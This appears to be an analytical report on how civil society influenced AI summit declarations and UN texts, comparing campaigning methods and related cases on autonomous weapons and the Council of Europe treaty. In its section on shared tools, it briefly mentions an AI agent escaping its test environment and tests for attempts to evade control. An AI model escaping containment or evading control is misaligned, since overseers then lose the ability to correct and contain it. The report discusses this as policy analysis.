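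Child protection was one of the most prominent themes in the co-chairs' summary, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). But the issue already had broad support. Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) reported that governments, UN agencies, technology companies and campaigners launched a joint coalition at the Dialogue. Advanced economies had also made commitments on age-appropriate AI and AI-generated abuse material in talks led by France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Civil society pressure seems to have worked best on an issue that few governments or companies would want to oppose publicly.

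The hosts' interests better explain which subjects each summit took up. Britain wanted to lead on frontier risk, and frontier risk was the only concern for which Bletchley produced a mechanism. South Korea added inclusivity to the programme but co-hosted with Britain, and the mechanism in Seoul was again about safety. The three mechanisms from France's summit suited its industrial plans, and India put access first.

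But a host's enthusiasm for a theme doesn't determine how strong the text is. India cared about access at least as much as France cared about public-interest AI, yet the New Delhi text contains four mentions and nothing stronger. A host's enthusiasm also can't explain the UN texts, because no single country chooses their theme.

The major powers' willingness to sign explains more of the difference in strength between the texts. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, which has three mechanisms, but signed the New Delhi declaration, which has none. However, major powers don't always weaken a text. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and set up further work on it. The Biden administration accepted that subject in 2023, but the Trump administration later opposed it.

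At the UN, less powerful governments can be reluctant too, as the division over human rights in Geneva showed. EJIL: Talk! also found that governments often called for some coordination of rules but proposed very little about where they could prevent AI from endangering peace and security. The Center on International Cooperation argued that the UN's universal membership gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. That would explain why capacity, to which almost nobody objects, appears throughout the texts.

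Six texts are too few to separate these causes cleanly, especially because the American government changed at about the same time as the hosts' priorities. On this evidence, hosts chose the subjects, and the most reluctant government whose signature they needed limited what the text could promise. Campaigners had some influence within those limits, mostly on subjects a host already wanted to pursue.

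### Does extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Many rights groups have argued that stories about human extinction draw officials' limited time, funders' money and journalists' space away from present harms such as biased welfare systems, because extinction is more dramatic. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race for them and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Companies may also prefer rules for future systems to rules for the ones they sell now.

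Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more than existential risk did.

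Research on other threats gives some support to this finding. Psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about a new danger should reduce concern about an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19.

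Both studies measured what the public worries about, but not how ministers divide the limited time at a two-day summit or the limited lines they can give each subject. Bengio's scientific report and Britain's safety institute did narrow their scope by dropping bias, but only the report gave frontier risk as a reason. Britain's new priority was national security, which is different from preventing human extinction.

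The six texts allow a rough check of whether extreme risk crowded out present harms. If it did, governments should have written least about rights and discrimination where they wrote most about catastrophe. They mentioned all three at Bletchley and in Seoul, and none of them in New Delhi. The Paris statement fits the crowding-out argument better, because it dropped frontier risk and gave more attention to jobs, energy and market concentration. However, a new host with its own priorities would have had the same effect.

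The argument is weak as an account of public opinion and stronger as an account of who gets invited and funded. Bletchley's attendance list and programme favoured people who worked on frontier AI, so critics had good reason to object. Removing extreme risk from later agendas didn't bring binding protection for the people those critics were worried about.

### Does a broad agenda dilute safety?

Safety groups have the opposite complaint, which the Future of Life Institute's proposal for two summit tracks reflected. They argue that addressing severe risk requires a few capable governments and companies to agree on technical details, such as how to test a model and when to stop. If the same meeting must also settle energy, jobs, languages and access, each subject gets a sentence and there is no time for the details. Governments can then sign a long list of good intentions and avoid more demanding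 commitments.

The changes in wording appear to support this. Singh and colleagues counted fewer references to AI safety at each successive summit and none by New Delhi. The Seoul plan for shared risk thresholds also disappeared when France broadened the programme.

Seoul and New Delhi both weaken the argument that broader agendas crowded out severe risk. Seoul's leaders added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and still supported safety institutes. New Delhi's declaration covers fewer of the ten concerns than the Paris statement and does not mention safety. On that argument, dropping rights, discrimination and market power should have left more room for severe risk.

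The number of governments involved affects how specific a text can be more than the number of subjects it covers. The first two summits involved far fewer countries than the New Delhi summit. In November 2026, a handful of governments and ten companies addressed loss of control again in the Paris Call, but left out rights. A small group can be more specific, but its text has no force in countries that did not join, and most of the people affected are not represented by any participating government.

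*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) found that countries outside the leading AI powers asked at the General Assembly in September for more say over the rules, more access to AI, and safety measures that would not widen the gap between countries. Pakistan supported slowing down frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

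### The same tools for both

A third view is that the same measures would serve both agendas. An independent tester with access to a model can check whether it is biased in ranking job applicants and whether it would help someone make a virus. An incident register can record a wrongful arrest based on faulty face recognition or an AI agent's escape from its test environment. Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent either kind of harm. On this view, groups that fight over which danger comes first are wasting effort they could put into winning measures useful against both.

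Advocates from each side have been moving towards this position. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, warned the Security Council about catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Concentration of power had been a main complaint of the critics outside Bletchley. Bengio also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. In the Global Network Initiative's July report, the five civil society coalitions had asked governments to converge on rules for incident reporting and risk assessment, and to cooperate on liability.

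The coalitions' proposals on liability are more detailed than most. They want courts to be able to trace a harm to a particular design choice, developers to publish how they manage risk, and responsibility to be divided fairly when several companies supply parts of one system. These measures would help both a family suing over a faulty medical decision and a government seeking compensation after an AI-enabled cyberattack.

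Groups that agree on the tools can still disagree about how to use them. The coalitions want benchmarks based on human rights law instead of "vendor-led metrics". In medicine, courts and welfare, they want compulsory minimum standards for how well a system works for different groups of people. They also want money for local research in places with many languages and weak infrastructure. Safety organisations mostly want tests for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to evade control. A single testing body could do all of this, but it would need different specialists and data for each, and the two sides could continue to compete within it for shares of a limited budget.

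The measures that both camps want made it into the six texts less than either camp's own themes did. None of the six mentions incident reporting or liability. At Bletchley, governments encouraged developers to use evaluations and planned to develop "tools for safety testing", but did not require independent testing. A likely explanation is that these measures would impose costs and duties on companies, and on governments that use AI themselves. Competition between safety and equity can't explain it, since both camps would have gained.

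In 2023, safety and equity groups competed over the theme of one summit and for about a hundred places at it. By 2026 they were asking for many of the same powers, and unions had joined safety organisations in signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Some official language had also come to combine their concerns. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) introduced the Geneva Dialogue by asking whether AI could benefit everyone safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm. However, none of the six final texts has both a mechanism for severe risk and one for workers, the environment or access.

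The sharper conflict now is between safety and access. As Pakistan pointed out, limits on who may train or use the most capable models would protect the lead of countries that already have them. Compulsory testing and incident reporting are less of a problem because they bind developers without keeping anyone from using AI. They would also give poorer countries information about the systems they buy, if those countries can see the results and help decide what the tests measure.

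## Which strategies changed the outcome

Campaigners did best when they gave officials a detailed proposal early and it required little of governments. Letters, speeches and side events during a summit drew attention to a cause, but there is no good evidence that any of them changed a declaration. Two campaigns outside the summits, on autonomous weapons and on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, suggest that persistent campaigning can persuade most governments without persuading the few whose agreement matters most.

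### Eight methods compared

The campaigns' budgets are not available on a comparable basis, so the table gives the kind of cost and not the amount.

| Method | Main cost | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying expertise and wording | Specialists' time, often for months | Before or during drafting |
| Sitting on official committees | Months of staff time | While the host plans the summit |
| Mass consultation | High for organisers, low for each participant | Before drafting |
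| Open letters timed to the event | Coordination and press work | In the last few days |
| Speaking inside the room | An invitation, travel and sometimes a visa | Usually after officials settle the text |
| Side events | Venues, travel and staff | During the same week |
| Alliances with sympathetic states | Years of contact with diplomats | At any stage, including closed talks |
| Tracking promises | Permanent research staff | Afterwards |

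Supplying expertise has the best record. Eight months before the Seoul summit, METR published its plan for when companies should stop developing a model, and the company pledges made at the summit have the same structure. The Simon Institute also gave early advice on the Global Digital Compact, but governments never added foundation models, the main subject of that advice, to the AI chapter. Companies were already using METR's idea and the summit's host wanted an agreement, which probably mattered as much as the quality of METR's proposal.

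Many groups can't afford this method. For *Beyond Code* (2024), Ki, Long and colleagues interviewed people from six organisations that had worked on European AI rules. The interviewees described the cost of getting legal help to draft amendments and hiring full-time technical experts. Some relied instead on academics, who had little time to spare.

Seats on official committees gave civil society more influence over projects than over declarations. Partnership on AI sat on the Paris steering committee, and its guidelines informed a pledge by companies on data workers. But negotiators cut the governance group's mapping exercise from the Paris statement at the last moment.

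The best evidence that the mass consultation before the Paris summit worked is the energy leaderboard, which closely resembles one of the experts' proposals. But the recommendations that would have held companies to account were dropped. Smaller consultations before Bletchley did slightly better. The British government credited them with getting bias included in the topics its AI Safety Institute would cover, though the change lasted only about fifteen months.

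Open letters take few resources, and a good one can help set an agenda. The 2023 statement on extinction appeared five months before Bletchley and probably made it easier to win support for a summit on extreme risk. The critics' letter, published two days before the summit, got wide news coverage but changed no wording in the Declaration. Letters published just before a summit get the most press coverage, but by then they are least likely to change the text.

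Speaking at a summit can also come too late to change its declaration. Amba Kak addressed leaders at Bletchley the day after they had published the Declaration. Marietje Schaake had more influence as chair of a roundtable, because officials discussed the notes with her before publishing them.

Side events are most useful for bringing campaigners together. Derechos Digitales thought the week in Delhi had helped groups from the Global South coordinate. Hickok and colleagues, who organised a side event there, concluded that wider participation "did little to connect" discussions at such events to the main decisions.

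Tracking promises can show who has broken them. The Future of Life Institute could fault OpenAI and Google DeepMind over their risk thresholds because the Seoul pledge was specific, but there is no clear evidence that the institute's grades led either company to change its policy. Governments face less scrutiny. When the Seoul ministers' plan for shared thresholds lapsed in Paris, there was no formal process for asking them why.

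There is no clear example of an alliance between campaigners and sympathetic governments changing a summit text. The best evidence on such alliances comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics, began warning in 2004 about weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Other campaigners virtually ignored its calls for a ban until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. In April 2013 a group of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Lawfare noted imitated the campaign that had won the 1997 ban on landmines.

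The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause inhumane injuries, soon voted unanimously to take up the issue, and discussions began in 2014. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, called the vote an important victory for the campaign. The claim is credible because the academics had made little progress for eight years before the larger NGOs joined them.

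By 2019 the coalition had more than 130 organisations in 60 countries, and its representatives were in the treaty meetings calling for a prohibition (Human Rights Watch, 2019). By 2024 it had over 250 organisations in more than 70 countries. That year states voted 161 to 3 for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, although Stop Killer Robots complained that a few heavily armed states had narrowed it before the vote.

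The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Campaigners still used the meetings to recruit like-minded states, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* explained, and hoped to move the negotiations to a friendlier forum later. Human Rights Watch (2022) wanted a process with majority voting, a deadline and NGO participation. The choice of forum also affected what was discussed. The Harvard International Human Rights Clinic observed that the laws of war had dominated the discussions at the expense of human rights.

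In September 2026 government experts finished a report meant to prepare for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the experts' report understated the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed starting negotiations at the existing treaty's November conference. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, did not, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

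On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and Stop Killer Robots calling it a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed it was enough to talk for a fourteenth year. A diplomat who attended told AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility".

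Thirteen years of work produced a large majority and a deadline, but not a treaty. The consensus rule let the countries with the most to lose limit what was agreed, much as reluctant signatories seem to have done at the AI summits. The delay matters because activists say armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts.

Unlike campaigners at the summits, the coalition on autonomous weapons could build on what it had won the year before, because the same states kept meeting under the same treaty. A campaign for AI red lines would probably need a similarly permanent forum, and some way to go ahead without governments that refuse.

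### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. According to *Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025), a preparatory committee spent 2019 to 2021 working out what a treaty might contain, then a new committee took over in 2022 and gave the drafting to a group that excluded civil society observers.

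The six people Ki and colleagues interviewed remembered the preparatory stage as a model of open participation. After 2022, observers learned of the closed group's decisions in plenary sessions and could only react to them. Strict deadlines left them little time to coordinate. Nearly all the official observer organisations came from Europe or North America, although groups in Africa and Latin America had published a joint call for wider input.

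Civil society groups protested against their exclusion in January and July 2023. They also wanted the treaty to cover companies as fully as public bodies and to contain no blanket exemption for national security, but they lost on both points. According to Ki and colleagues, the United States pressed for separate treatment of the private sector, and other negotiators badly wanted the United States to join. The resulting "opt-in" arrangement lets each country decide whether the treaty applies to its private sector.

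One interviewee thought the open letters had been ineffective, and another said their organisation's impact had been limited to promoting particular arguments and influencing a few countries. But two organisations believed they had influenced the treaty's human rights language. Because the drafting took place in private, outsiders can't easily check these accounts.

The EU's AI Act is a similar case. The European Parliament adopted one coalition's position on banning mass surveillance, but the text agreed in closed talks with the European Commission and member states in December 2023 did not include it. States also removed the safeguards on internet shutdowns from the Global Digital Compact during a closed stage of negotiations. Campaigners seem to need access to drafts most when they are trying to keep wording they have already won.

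UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics came out of a more open process. Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first draft, and more than 600 participants sent over 50,000 comments through an online consultation. The final text included AI impact assessments, which many civil society groups had supported. Member states still negotiated it among themselves, and it is not binding. Governments may be more willing to open a process when nobody can enforce the result, so openness alone may not explain why campaigners did better there.

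Campaigners also worked on the Council of Europe treaty after governments had adopted it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American nonprofit, wrote to the Canadian government in December 2024 asking it to sign, and Canada signed in February 2025. Gálvez Callirgos considers this a tangible result. The timing is consistent with that view, but Canada had taken part in the negotiations as an observer and may have intended to sign anyway.

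### What campaigners think of their own influence

Gálvez Callirgos also surveyed 85 organisations in June 2025 for Globethics, a Geneva-based ethics foundation. Most were in Africa, with others in Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. About half had taken part in AI governance in the previous three years. These organisations rated their own influence at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (high).

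Respondents were less confident about civil society as a whole. They ranked large technology companies and rich countries' regulators as the most influential actors in AI governance and put civil society last. Their confidence may differ because a group can be proud of its achievements in its own country and still feel powerless internationally. Forty-two organisations had worked with academics, 21 had run public campaigns and 16 had joined government consultations, but only eight had worked on international negotiations, so the survey is weak evidence about the summits.

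The respondents' main barriers were a lack of money (60%), technical expertise (49%) and staff (42%). Asked what would help most, 59% chose training, 54% chose funding and 41% chose better coordination. Only 21% chose a government commitment to consult them.

Ki and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, arguing that institutions exclude civil society even when it has the expertise, because officials value knowledge of society less than technical knowledge. The difference may come from the samples. The people they interviewed had already got into the process and found their access narrowing, while many of the Globethics respondents had never got in.

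Both studies have serious limits. Gálvez Callirgos found respondents through Globethics' own networks, counted universities as civil society, and relied on groups to judge themselves. Nearly half the organisations had more than 50 staff, so the survey may understate the problems of small ones. Ki and colleagues, master's students in Geneva, interviewed six of the 17 organisations they contacted and acknowledged paying too little attention to the Global South.

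Lenoir, Galissaire and Lucas (2025), in *AI Governance*, drew on three private seminars with more than 40 experts and heard similar complaints about money, time and token invitations. All this research records how people experienced the process, so it cannot show whether they changed a text.

### Conditions for success

Acting early is close to essential. The groups with the best claims to influence made their case before officials settled the wording. But acting early was not enough for the Simon Institute or for the thousands who joined the Paris consultation.

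Campaigners had more influence when the host government already shared their goals. French officials wanted a public-interest AI foundation, and the British government wanted companies to publish safety policies, so campaigners who supported these ideas could help shape them. Those who wanted Britain to discuss trade union rights, or India to discuss surveillance, had no similar opportunity.

Published drafts help campaigners make precise requests. The July 2024 joint brief on the Compact could cite the draft by paragraph. Most of its requests still failed, so seeing the draft let the organisations argue their case but gave them little influence over the result.

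Money affects who can use that chance. Ki and colleagues' interviewees said that large companies have offices in Brussels and can easily afford flights and hotels, while people invited from the Global South often had trouble getting visas. Online meetings are cheaper, but much of the persuasion happens in informal conversations around the official sessions. One interviewee said it took years of being present before they could message parliamentary assistants directly. Hickok and colleagues argue that paying for travel is not enough, and want support for research, coordination and setting an agenda.

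Funding is getting worse. Gálvez Callirgos cites surveys in which more than two-thirds of digital rights groups in Global Majority countries had cut back their programmes. Many groups also had no participating government to lobby. The UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven international initiatives it examined up to 2024, which included the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The UN Dialogue and the New Delhi summit have since included many more countries.

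Demands that required little of governments have done best. These include training, child protection and voluntary company pledges, but not legal liability or surveillance bans. This makes influence harder to prove, because governments might have accepted the easier demands without any campaign. The case for METR's influence is stronger than most, mainly because its design was so distinctive.

Of these conditions, the two that seem to matter most are a willing host and a demand that requires governments to give up little. Campaigners on the Compact had several months and several drafts, and still could not get governments to limit mass surveillance. Campaigners can choose when to act and what to ask for, but they have less control over what a government will give up.

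### Does taking part lend legitimacy to weak texts?

Some critics think civil society should be more willing to stay away from summits. A host can point to thousands of consultation responses and a hall full of NGOs, then publish a text that changes very little. According to Ki and colleagues' summary, Madeline Carr argued in 2015 that civil society's role in internet governance helps governments and companies by giving "the impression of consultation" without causing them much trouble. An interviewee in the same study said that official meetings can feel like a box-ticking exercise. Attending also takes staff away from national campaigns, where a group may have more influence.

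Participants reply that their work should not be judged by a single text. The same interviewee had found many decision-makers open to serious discussion once they met. Contacts made at one meeting can be useful at the next, and a vague promise gives campaigners something to quote later. Ki and colleagues go further, arguing that without civil society, companies would have dominated the European talks and the rules would have served their profits. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without the campaigners.

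The autonomous weapons campaign is good evidence for the reply. It produced no treaty in its first decade, but it kept the subject on the agenda and more groups joined it. Similarly, campaigners believe the treaty banning nuclear weapons has strengthened the taboo against using them, even though the nuclear powers reject the treaty. That effect is hard to measure.

The reply is less convincing for the AI summits. Norms can build up only if governments carry them from one text to the next, and in New Delhi they dropped the language on rights and market power that they had accepted in Paris. The UN offers more continuity. Campaigners cited the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution in both 2024 and 2026, and the Dialogue will meet every year. On this evidence, groups with little money should prioritize the UN and be more selective about summits.

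Groups can take part without endorsing the process, as Access Now and its allies did with the Compact. Hosts could answer some of the criticism by explaining what they did with the advice they received. Lenoir and colleagues want a duty to respond to contributions, and Gálvez Callirgos proposes that international organisations publish reports showing where comments changed a text. Such a report would not commit a government to anything in the declaration itself, and it would help campaigners decide whether the next consultation was worth their time.
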